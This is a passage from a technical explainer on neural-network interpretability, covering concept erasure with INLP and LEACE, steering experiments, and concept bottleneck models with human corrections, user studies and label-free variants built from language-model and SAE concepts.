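In two of the three cases, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its large effects are not evidence that BERT uses the information. LEACE had a larger effect than random removal in every case, but its effect was often much smaller than INLP's, at about 4 points instead of 21 for broad parts of speech.

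Another control gives the removed labels back to the network and retrains its last part. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed something besides the concept. Recovery is weaker evidence that only the concept was removed. In the original experiment, accuracy rose to 97.3% with the labels for broad parts of speech, higher than before the removal, so the labels and extra training can evidently make up for unrelated damage.

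LEACE is precise enough to apply at every layer, a procedure its creators call concept scrubbing. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits both originally and after random removal, but 1.73 after scrubbing with LEACE. With SAL, a cruder method, it needed 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 for a baseline that uses only word frequencies. The models clearly depend on something that LEACE removed, but the researchers would have overestimated how much if they had used only SAL.

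The removed information needn't be the named concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe gave some weight to features other than the concept, even in a set-up designed to be as favourable as possible. LEACE has the same problem, because making the averages equal also removes correlated information. If birds with black wings usually have pointed beaks, erasing black wings removes some information about beaks, and that loss may lower the blackbird score. The best remedy is to fit the eraser on photographs where wing colour and beak shape vary independently.

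Linear erasure can also remove too little. Suppose striped pictures have activations $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ and other pictures have $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, all equally often. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can detect stripes by checking whether the two signs agree. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear reading can also remain informative when used to rank inputs. Suppose two thirds of striped pictures have a reading of −1, the rest have 2, and all other pictures have 0. Both groups average 0, but two thirds of the striped pictures rank below every picture without stripes.

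Backup pathways can make a concept look unimportant when it isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off one node never changes the output, because the other is sufficient. Erasing a concept from a whole layer would remove both copies if they are in that layer, but not a copy that bypasses it or one that a later layer computes again. Erasing the concept from every layer helps with this. If erasing it from a single layer has no effect, one can conclude at most that the network didn't need the concept there.

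### Adding the concept

Steering usually moves the network's activations along the concept's direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, but steering can also add a concept. In the toy layer, adding $2v$ to the photograph at $(5, 0)$ moves it to $(6.2, 1.6)$. If the gradients stay the same, the blackbird score rises by 0.8 and the cardinal score falls by 2. Such specific changes are less likely to happen by accident than a general drop in accuracy, which almost any damage to the network causes.

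Adding a concept can also reveal a pathway that removing it misses. In the tiny network with two copies, setting one node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1. It makes sense to try both methods, because removal can also reveal what adding misses. In a network that outputs 1 only if both nodes are 1, switching off either node when both are on changes the output, but switching one on has no effect if the other is off.

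In the best-known steering experiment, Anthropic researchers fixed the strength of the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction can make the model write about the bridge, so the label is probably at least partly right. It is much weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the direction, because the activations were far outside their usual range.

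For example, a later neuron might have an input of −4 for every ordinary photograph and output zero whenever its input is negative. Small steps don't affect the network's output through this neuron, but a step that raises its input by 10 switches it on. The network's output may then change through a pathway that no real photograph would activate.

The analyst can reduce this risk by keeping the readings within the range found in real photographs, or by copying one from a photograph that shows the concept. Even then, the combination with the other activations may be unusual. She should also take steps of the same length in random directions and check that unrelated classes don't change as much. If the attempt fails, she may only have chosen a poor direction, as the weak steering results for SAEs in AxBench suggest. The test is simpler in a concept bottleneck model, because she can overwrite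 the concept's value directly.

### New data and a proposed reform

All of these effects can depend on the examples used to find them. The LEACE paper fitted its erasers on about 4 million tokens and measured the damage on another 4 million from the same source. This prevents the result from depending on quirks of the first sample, but both samples contain the same correlations. For the gull classifier, a more demanding test would use gulls on rooftops and other birds on water. If the analyst first predicts which of these photographs the network will misclassify, she can't adjust her explanation to fit the result.

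*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations in general as statistical estimates. Researchers would state their question and the kinds of explanation they allow, then report how well the best explanation fits and how much it varies between samples and random starting values. They would also compare it with controls, such as random networks, and say whether their claim concerns what the network encodes or what causes its output. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. In the tiny network with two copies, for example, each node alone explains the ordinary outputs, and only setting the nodes by hand shows that both are connected to the output.

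Much of this checking takes little compute. The significance test is valid with only 20 random networks, and some of the other controls require at most one extra run of the network. The control has to suit the method, however. Randomly rotating the activation space, one of the paper's suggestions, is a sensible way to test whether single neurons are special, but it is nearly useless for a linear probe, because the probe can learn a direction rotated to match.

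Adopting the controls and reporting uncertainty seems worthwhile even if one rejects the paper's broader framework. It is harder to choose between explanations that predict the same results in every test performed. Better statistics can't settle this without an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, and in a large network nobody may know in advance which experiment that is. The paper exempts exploratory work, such as searching for concepts to test later.

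## Building a concept bottleneck model and correcting its concepts by hand

It takes so much work to check whether an ordinary network uses a concept partly because information can reach the output along many paths. A CBM has only one path by design. The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one per named concept, and the label predictor $f$ receives nothing else:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

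Suppose a toy model uses two concepts to distinguish two bird species. For a photograph of species A, the encoder outputs 0.2 for "black wings" and 0.9 for "hooked bill". The label predictor gives species A a score of $3 \cdot \text{wings} + 1 \cdot \text{bill} = 1.5$ and species B a score of $2 \cdot \text{bill} = 1.8$, so the model predicts B. The bird does have black wings, so a birder who looks at the two concept values can tell that the one for "black wings" is too low.

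*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the design assumes the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label. If a third species also had black wings and a hooked bill, no label predictor could tell it from species A, however clear the photograph.

Researchers had built similar models for faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple method. They took an existing network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and trained those neurons to match the concept labels. Knab and colleagues' survey covers more than 100 papers, of which 2 appeared in 2020 and 50 in 2025.

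### Three ways to train the two halves

Training requires examples with both concept labels and task labels. A concept loss penalises wrong concept values, and a task loss penalises a wrong final label. For yes-or-no concepts, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Both concepts are present in the toy photograph, so the concept loss is $-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.9 \approx 1.71$. The two species scores correspond to a probability of about 0.43 for A, so the task loss is $-\ln 0.43 \approx 0.85$.

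In independent training, the two halves never meet. The encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the label predictor learns from the true concept values. Only afterwards does the label predictor receive the encoder's outputs. In sequential training, the encoder comes first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

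where $L_Y$ is the task loss, $L_C$ the concept loss, $y_i$ the true label of example $i$ and $c_{ij}$ the true value of its concept $j$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda = 1$, the toy photograph has a total loss of 2.57, two thirds of it from the concepts. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the total is 0.87 and almost all of it comes from the species. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with an oddly narrow layer, and with a very large $\lambda$ it behaves like a sequential one.

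The main argument for sequential training is that the label predictor can adapt to the encoder's outputs. If the encoder rarely outputs more than 0.6 for birds with black wings, a label predictor trained on those outputs can learn to treat 0.6 as a clear yes. Joint training goes further by also letting the encoder's concept values shift in ways that help predict the label. The argument for independent training is that the label predictor learns from true concept values, which are also what it receives when a person corrects a concept. In a sequential model, a corrected value of 1 may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training.

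### Soft and hard concept values

The toy model uses soft values, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A hard bottleneck rounds them first, so the label predictor would receive 0 for the wings and 1 for the bill. Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty and usually lowers accuracy, but it makes it harder for a concept's value to carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage.

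Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also tested a compromise. The model treats each soft value as a probability, draws five random sets of hard values and averages the resulting predictions. For the toy bird, about one draw in five would have black wings and favour species A. Predictions from hard or sampled values started with a higher task error than those from soft values, but the gap closed quickly once the researchers corrected well-chosen concepts.

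Correcting a concept by hand is more complicated in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers, because the label predictor receives logits instead of probabilities. A logit $\ell$ corresponds to the probability $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so 0.2 becomes about −1.4 and 0.9 becomes about 2.2. Certainty would need an infinite logit, so a person can't mark a concept as present by entering a 1. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the values found in training for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits had a higher species error (22.4% against 19.9%) but responded better to corrections.

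### The original results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on CUB, with the 112 attributes described earlier, and on 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). For the X-rays, the models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The task is close to an ideal case for a bottleneck because radiologists use these features to assign the grade.

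The initiative graded most of these X-ray features only in participants who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else, so the concept labels contain some information about the grade that isn't in the X-ray.

They compared the three kinds of CBM with a standard network that ignores concepts, and with a multitask network that predicts both the concepts and the label but doesn't compute the label from the concepts. Errors on the X-rays are root mean squared errors, measured in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts.

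| Model | X-rays: task error | X-rays: concept error | CUB: task error | CUB: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network (concepts read by a probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

Koh and colleagues call the task errors comparable. That is right for the X-rays, where the sequential CBM also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. It seems generous for CUB, where the independent and sequential CBMs misclassify about 7 more birds in every 100 than the standard network. The multitask network had the same concept labels and did best of all on CUB, so the labels evidently helped and the bottleneck itself caused the loss.

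The CBMs' advantage is clearer in the concept errors. On CUB, the CBMs had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the probes. Unlike accuracy, F1 would be 0 for a probe that always predicted "no", so the probes' score shows that the standard network had still learned a good deal about the attributes.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path, and for testing they shuffled the pairings. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48–50% for the three CBMs. A plausible reason is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears on many backgrounds and the encoder is less likely to learn to rely on any one of them. Still, a model with 48% error is hardly robust, and Koh and colleagues don't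 expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

Later work has been more critical of the idea that a bottleneck makes a model understandable. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list leakage, encoders that still predict a concept when the relevant part of the image is masked, and small input changes that alter the concepts but not the label. They also call the effectiveness of human corrections an open question.

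### Correcting a concept

The birder can intervene on the toy model by overwriting the value for "black wings" with 1. Species A now scores $3 \cdot 1 + 0.9 = 3.9$, species B stays at 1.8, and the model correctly predicts A. Any "black wings" value above 0.3 would have been enough. Changing the bill value from 0.9 to 1 would not have corrected the prediction, since A would score 1.6 and B would score 2.

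An intervention changes only a value inside the model, so the concept doesn't have to cause the label for the correction to help. For example, correcting the value for swelling can improve the model's arthritis grade even if swelling only accompanies the disease. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes editing the input instead, for instance by digitally enhancing the dots on a picture of skin until the encoder detects them. This also tests the encoder, but it takes more effort than overwriting a number.

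Koh and colleagues simulated the person by copying true concept values from the data sets. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent CBM started slightly worse than the others but did best once all ten concepts were correct, as one would expect from its training. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's "concepts" differed too much from the real ones for true values to help. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues say they don't know why.

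On CUB, corrections also improved accuracy substantially, but only after several had been made. The simulation overstates their benefit, because all birds of a species share the same concept labels and every correction therefore also gives the model part of the answer. Shin and colleagues found that correcting all the concepts on CUB reduced the error to 0%. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that experts labelled individually, the error was still about 29%. The SkinCon figure is probably a better guide to what corrections can do when the concepts don't determine the label.

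### Which concept to ask about first

An expert's time is expensive, and 112 concepts are far too many to check for each photograph. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept. These are the values the rules give in the toy example before any correction, and each rule picks the concept with the higher value:

| Rule | "Black wings" | "Hooked bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: 1 divided by the distance from 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
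| Contribution: the value times its weights in the label predictor | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Expected change in the label probabilities | 0.127 | 0.011 |
| Expected drop in uncertainty about the label | 0.132 | 0.011 |
| Actual error of the concept value | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The expected change for concept $i$ is

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

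where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted value, $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the label probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The contribution rule picks the bill, which is already nearly right. The last rule requires the true values, so it is only useful as a benchmark.

On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections with random choice and 12 with the uncertainty rule. But a person who looks at a wing answers all the wing-colour concepts at once. When Shin and colleagues corrected such groups together, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with the uncertainty rule, a much smaller but still worthwhile reduction. On SkinCon, expected change worked best, but its lead over random choice was smaller than on CUB.

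No rule for choosing which concept to correct is best in every setting. Choosing by expected drop in uncertainty did worse than choosing at random in sequential and joint models, and the ranking of the rules also changed with the number of classes that had similar concepts. The amount of computation a rule needs rarely matters, because the label predictor is usually tiny and an expert's time costs far more. The two "expected" rules run the label predictor $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, which is 226 times for 112 concepts.

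A more basic weakness is that the practical rules rely on the encoder's own probabilities, so they can miss its confident mistakes, which are the ones the birder most needs to find. If the encoder had output 0.01 for the black wings instead of 0.2, both the uncertainty rule and the expected-change rule would have selected the bill for her to check.

A simpler approach is to learn a fixed order from held-out data. Koh and colleagues did this for the X-rays, ranking each concept by how much correcting it alone improved the grade. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) includes a "Greedy" policy of this type, and another called CooP with three weights to tune on held-out data. Easy cases may need no corrections, so with a batch of cases it helps to share a fixed total number of corrections between them. Shin and colleagues found this more effective than giving every case the same number.

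The number of corrections a case needs depends heavily on the data. In Shin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, halving the error took 2 corrections with moderately noisy inputs and 17 with very noisy ones. When half of the relevant concepts were missing from the bottleneck, an error of about 13% remained even after correcting all the others.

### Corrections that do harm

A concept's large weight amplifies a mistaken correction as much as a correct one. If the toy bird had belonged to species B and had brown wings, a birder who mistook them for black would have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that trained bottleneck models that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones.

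An expert should override a CBM only where she is more reliable than the model. A CBM with a concept error of 3.4% gets about 4 of CUB's 112 concepts wrong in a typical photograph, while a birder who is right 90% of the time and overwrites everything would leave about 11 wrong. Even if her average accuracy is high, it doesn't show where she is more reliable than the model. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to automate this choice by training the model to decide when to defer to an expert who may be wrong.

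An expert who is unsure about a concept could enter a probability. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, simulated this on chest X-rays and on sums of handwritten digits. Even a little uncertainty made interventions much less effective. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an uncertain answer contains less information than a certain one. But models trained on uncertain concept labels worked better with uncertain interventions, so part of the loss came from training only on labels given with certainty. Too much uncertainty in the training labels made the results worse again.

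Real uncertainty is also harder to convert into numbers. CUB's annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and somebody has to decide what probability each mark stands for. For a concept with several options, such as wing colour, a single mark also doesn't show which other colours the annotator had in mind. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels for CUB in which people gave a probability for each option.

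Some failures come from the correction procedure, not the expert. When a bird's wings are out of sight, a common practice, also described in Koh and colleagues' appendix, is to set every wing-colour concept to 0. This marks the wings as not black, for example, when they are only not visible. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so ideally the corrections would have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original value. The obvious remedy is to leave the model's predictions unchanged for parts that are out of sight.

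The majority vote on CUB's labels causes a subtler problem for birds that differ from most of their species, such as black terns with white underparts. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on majority labels may recognise such a tern only if its underparts are set to "black". A user would then have to enter a value she can see is false. They point out that the consequences could be worse if the concepts included race or gender.

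On SkinCon, corrections increased the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to select which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concepts were incomplete and that the soft values carried extra information, which correcting them to 0 or 1 erases. An increase in error after correcting concepts to their true values is therefore a warning sign of a problem with the bottleneck.

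### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections should be most valuable when the input is unusual, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, partly by adding noise to CUB photographs. With a plain CBM, accuracy after correcting all concepts was the same for noisy and normal photographs, because the label predictor then receives only the corrected values. When only some concepts are corrected, errors in the others can still affect the prediction, and noisy inputs tend to have more of these errors.

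Many newer models give the label predictor information from outside the named concepts, through a side channel or by representing each concept with a long list of numbers. This improves accuracy on normal inputs, but the extra information stays in place after a correction. Suppose species B's score also includes a term computed directly from the photograph, usually about 0.1. If noise raises that term to 3, B scores 4.8, which exceeds A's corrected score of 3.9. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". In their tests, one such model remained clearly worse on noisy inputs even with every concept corrected. Their own model reduces the extra information when the encoder's prediction of a concept is uncertain, since uncertainty tends to be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

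### Corrections by real people

Most evidence for interventions comes from simulations, some of which are too easy. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from "human intervention" on the classes its model most often misclassified. The intervention added the correct class's top concept to a text description of the image, but a real user who doesn't know the class couldn't choose that concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a better control, which raises the same number of concept values but shuffles which concept each label refers to. If the real labels help more than the shuffled ones, the gain depends on what the concepts mean.

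In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 participants with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a CBM. Seven of them made 93 interventions in total, only 14 of which changed the model's label. The interventions mostly made the concept values more accurate but did not generally make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. A study of 12 people can't rule out a useful effect, but this one shows that experts may correct concepts to which the label predictor gives little weight.

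The same paper reports a study in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Showing them the concepts improved their decisions. Interventions had no statistically significant effect overall, but among people given a deliberately weakened model, those who intervened did better than those who didn't (84.3% against 75.7%). Only 23 of the 52 people who could intervene chose to, so these groups are small and self-selected.

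*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far and much more informative. It analysed data from 705 participants, who either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The models had only six concepts, and for the sparrow task the researchers chose photographs in which all six were visible and checked the labels by hand.

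| Support | Emails: participants' accuracy | Sparrows: participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts, with corrections allowed | 83% | 83% |

People did clearly better with support from a CBM than without it on both tasks. The evidence that seeing the concepts helps more than seeing only the label is weaker, and no difference between the three kinds of support was statistically significant overall. But an explanation should help most when the model is wrong, and for emails that the model misclassified, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

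People were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where the concepts included vaguer ones such as "time pressure", the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow classifications with at least one correction were more accurate than those without (88% against 79%), but there was no such difference for emails.

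About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is barely significantly higher than the accuracy of people who saw only the label ($p = 0.049$). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that those who made corrections may simply have been more motivated, but note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This is a fair reply, but a borderline result after dropping a third of a group is still weak evidence that corrections help.

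Participants in neither study were told which concept to check. The simulations suggest that the choice of concept matters a great deal, and a prompt such as "please check the chest" might also get people who never touched the controls to use them. Adding a group to the sparrow experiment would be an easy way to test this.

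## Building a bottleneck without hand-labelled concepts

The usual way to train a CBM requires a label for every concept on every training example. CUB has such labels, but few other data sets do. One of the models below uses 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs, so labelling them by hand would require nearly 6 billion labels. For X-rays or skin lesions, only specialists could provide the labels.

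The methods in this section avoid this by starting from an already trained network. They leave it unchanged and learn a small layer that maps its activations to concepts, followed by a label predictor. The methods differ in where the concepts and their values come from.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Source of the concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | An expert, a labelled data set or a database of facts | CAVs trained on other photographs, or text vectors |
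| Label-free CBM | A language model | A layer trained to imitate an image-text model |
| Discover-then-name CBM | SAE directions | The SAE's own strengths |
| Mechanistic CBM | SAE directions | A layer trained on a multimodal model's answers |

### Projecting a network onto concept directions

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one CAV per concept, typically on 50 pairs of pictures with and without it. The pictures can come from a different data set than the task. For a photograph with activations $a$, the value of concept $i$ with CAV $v_i$ is

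$$c_i = \frac{a \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

which is simply the reading along the CAV if the CAV has length 1. A linear label predictor then learns the classes from these values, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that an ordinary probe, even an accurate one, doesn't show how to change a network's activations so that only one concept changes. In a post-hoc CBM, the user can overwrite the concept's predicted value directly, because the label predictor receives only these values.

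If the concepts aren't sufficient for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the finished model and add a side channel, a second predictor trained directly on the activations to make up for what the concepts miss. The table shows accuracy for the first three data sets and AUC for the skin lesions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

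| Data set | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the post-hoc CBM matches the original network on both sets of skin lesions with only eight concepts. This is about right for HAM10000 but not for the other set, where performance falls from 0.821 to 0.736. The reported loss of about 2 points on CUB is also doubtful, because it is measured against a baseline accuracy of 61.2%. A later paper reports 76.7% for a bird network from the same public collection, and against that baseline the post-hoc CBM loses about 18 points.

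The side channel recovers most of the accuracy, but the concept weights then explain only part of each prediction. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes a variant that gives the label predictor both the concept values and the raw activations. This variant has the same drawback.

For some networks, concepts can be defined without example pictures. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. If the network to be explained is CLIP's image encoder, the text encoder's vector for the word "stripes" can replace the CAV. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as that cats have whiskers. Accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100, though some of the gain may be due to these models having more concepts than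 the CAV versions (206 and 527 instead of 170).

A linear label predictor also lets people correct the whole model instead of one prediction at a time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine classifiers with a known flaw. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat. Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the highest weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense to them. They removed 3.7 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per classifier.

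On photographs without the misleading object, accuracy for the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. Retraining the label predictor on photographs without the object raised accuracy further, to 82.4%. This is good evidence that people can correct obvious mistakes by editing the weights on named concepts, though it is much easier to see that a cat is irrelevant to "keyboard" than it would be to recognise most spurious features in a medical model.

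### Asking a language model for the concepts

CLIP's text vectors work only for CLIP's own image encoder. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP as a labeller instead, so that they can convert any image network:

1. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to.
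2. They delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or hardly present in the training pictures according to CLIP.
3. They compute CLIP's score for every remaining concept on every training picture, and train a linear layer on the network's activations to reproduce these scores.
4. They drop the concepts that the layer reproduces badly, and train a sparse label predictor on the rest.

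The third step trains the layer to match CLIP's scores mainly on pictures where a concept is strong. To do this, the researchers standardise both sets of numbers, cube them, and maximise the cosine between them. For example, if the standardised scores for "black wings" on five photographs are 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, cubing turns them into 8 and four values of about −0.13. The photograph of the bird with black wings then accounts for 99.9% of the vector's squared length instead of 80%, so small differences among the other four have little effect on the cosine.

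The method reached 74.3% accuracy on CUB, against 76.7% for the original network, without using any of CUB's attributes. On ImageNet it reached 72.0%, against 76.1%. Once the activations had been saved, training took less than four hours on every data set. The models still had 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, which is a lot for a person to read.

The recipe is easy to apply elsewhere. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) used a modified version for photographs of 200 activities. But general image-text models have learned little about specialist concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of blue-whitish veils, a sign of melanoma. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images and used the newer language model GPT-4o to propose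 the concepts. This should help with unfamiliar terms, but the filters still compare the concepts only with the image-text model's scores. If those scores are wrong for "blue-whitish veil", the bottleneck can reproduce them perfectly and pass every filter.

### Starting from the network's own concepts

The concepts a language model suggests are only guesses about what a task needs. Some of its suggestions for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch", aren't visible in a photograph. The alternative is to extract concepts from the network first and build the bottleneck from those.

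In 2024, Rao and colleagues introduced the discover-then-name CBM, which needs no hand-labelled concepts. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, they train an SAE on CLIP's activations and use the strengths of its directions as the concept values. They give each direction the name whose text vector lies closest to it. The method works only with CLIP, and the closest available word may not be a good name.

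*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from a network's activations, then uses a multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text) to summarise and score them. It then chooses a set of concepts, rebuilds each picture's vector from a few of them, and trains a linear layer to predict the class from the rebuilt vector.

The mechanistic CBM, which *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* introduced in March 2026, treats each name as a hypothesis and doesn't use the SAE's strengths as concept values. The SAE only suggests concepts and finds pictures to label:

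1. Train an SAE on the activations of the finished network and remove directions that are almost never active.
2. Name each remaining direction. The multimodal model GPT-4.1 receives ten pictures that strongly activate it, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the inactive pictures are random and half resemble the active ones, so that the model has to find a precise description. It may not use class names. Directions with almost identical names become one concept.
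3. For each concept, choose up to 1,000 pictures, half active and half inactive, and ask GPT-4.1 whether each one shows the concept. It receives 25 pictures at a time, along with the 25 that activate the direction most.
4. Train a new concept layer on these answers, ignoring every combination of picture and concept that GPT-4.1 didn't label. Then train a sparse label predictor on its outputs.

The third step makes the method affordable. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, and labelling all 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $370. The final count was 278 concepts for CUB and 73 for ISIC2018, a set of skin photographs with seven diagnoses.

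The paper compares the method with the label-free CBM, the discover-then-name CBM and a version of VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM gets its concepts from a language model and its labels from Grounding DINO, which finds objects in images from text descriptions. The accuracies below are for label predictors so sparse that, on average, five concepts make up at least 95% of the contributions to a class score.

| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
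|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name CBM (better of two versions) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM (modified) | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because labelling the whole data set would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor. The mechanistic CBM leads by a wide margin on all three data sets. Its explanations also look better in the paper's examples. It recognised a great grey shrike mainly by "black mask across eyes", while the discover-then-name model's top concepts for the same photograph included "kramer" and "flea".

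The results depend heavily on GPT-4.1. With the open model InternVL3.5 instead, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, below that of the label-free CBM. The open model tended to give many directions similar, generic names, which left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. The published error margins come from three training runs that shared the same labels, so they don't include the variation from repeating the mining or the naming.

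High accuracy also does not show that the new model explains the original network. The new model's label predictor learns from the true classes, not from the original network's predictions, so the two models could make different mistakes. Anyone using the new model to understand the original should measure how often the two agree, especially where the original is wrong.

The paper also tested how much the concept names matter by replacing them with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the pictures. On CUB, the real names gave higher accuracy with three to five concepts per prediction but hardly helped with ten or more. In the original VLG-CBM, which looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes it belongs to, random phrases reached nearly the accuracy of the original network with one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that can be present only in pictures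 of one species is practically a label for that species, whatever it is called.

GPT-4.1's answers weren't especially accurate either. For 293 of CUB's attributes, they matched the human labels 69.5% of the time, or 65.9% without the reference pictures. Showing one picture at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. These figures may understate the answers' accuracy, because the human labels contain many errors, but they are still too low for the names to be trusted without checking.

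The new concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's answers on test images well, with an average AUC of 0.90 on CUB and 0.81 on ISIC2018. This shows that the answers are consistent enough to learn, but GPT-4.1 could be consistently wrong.

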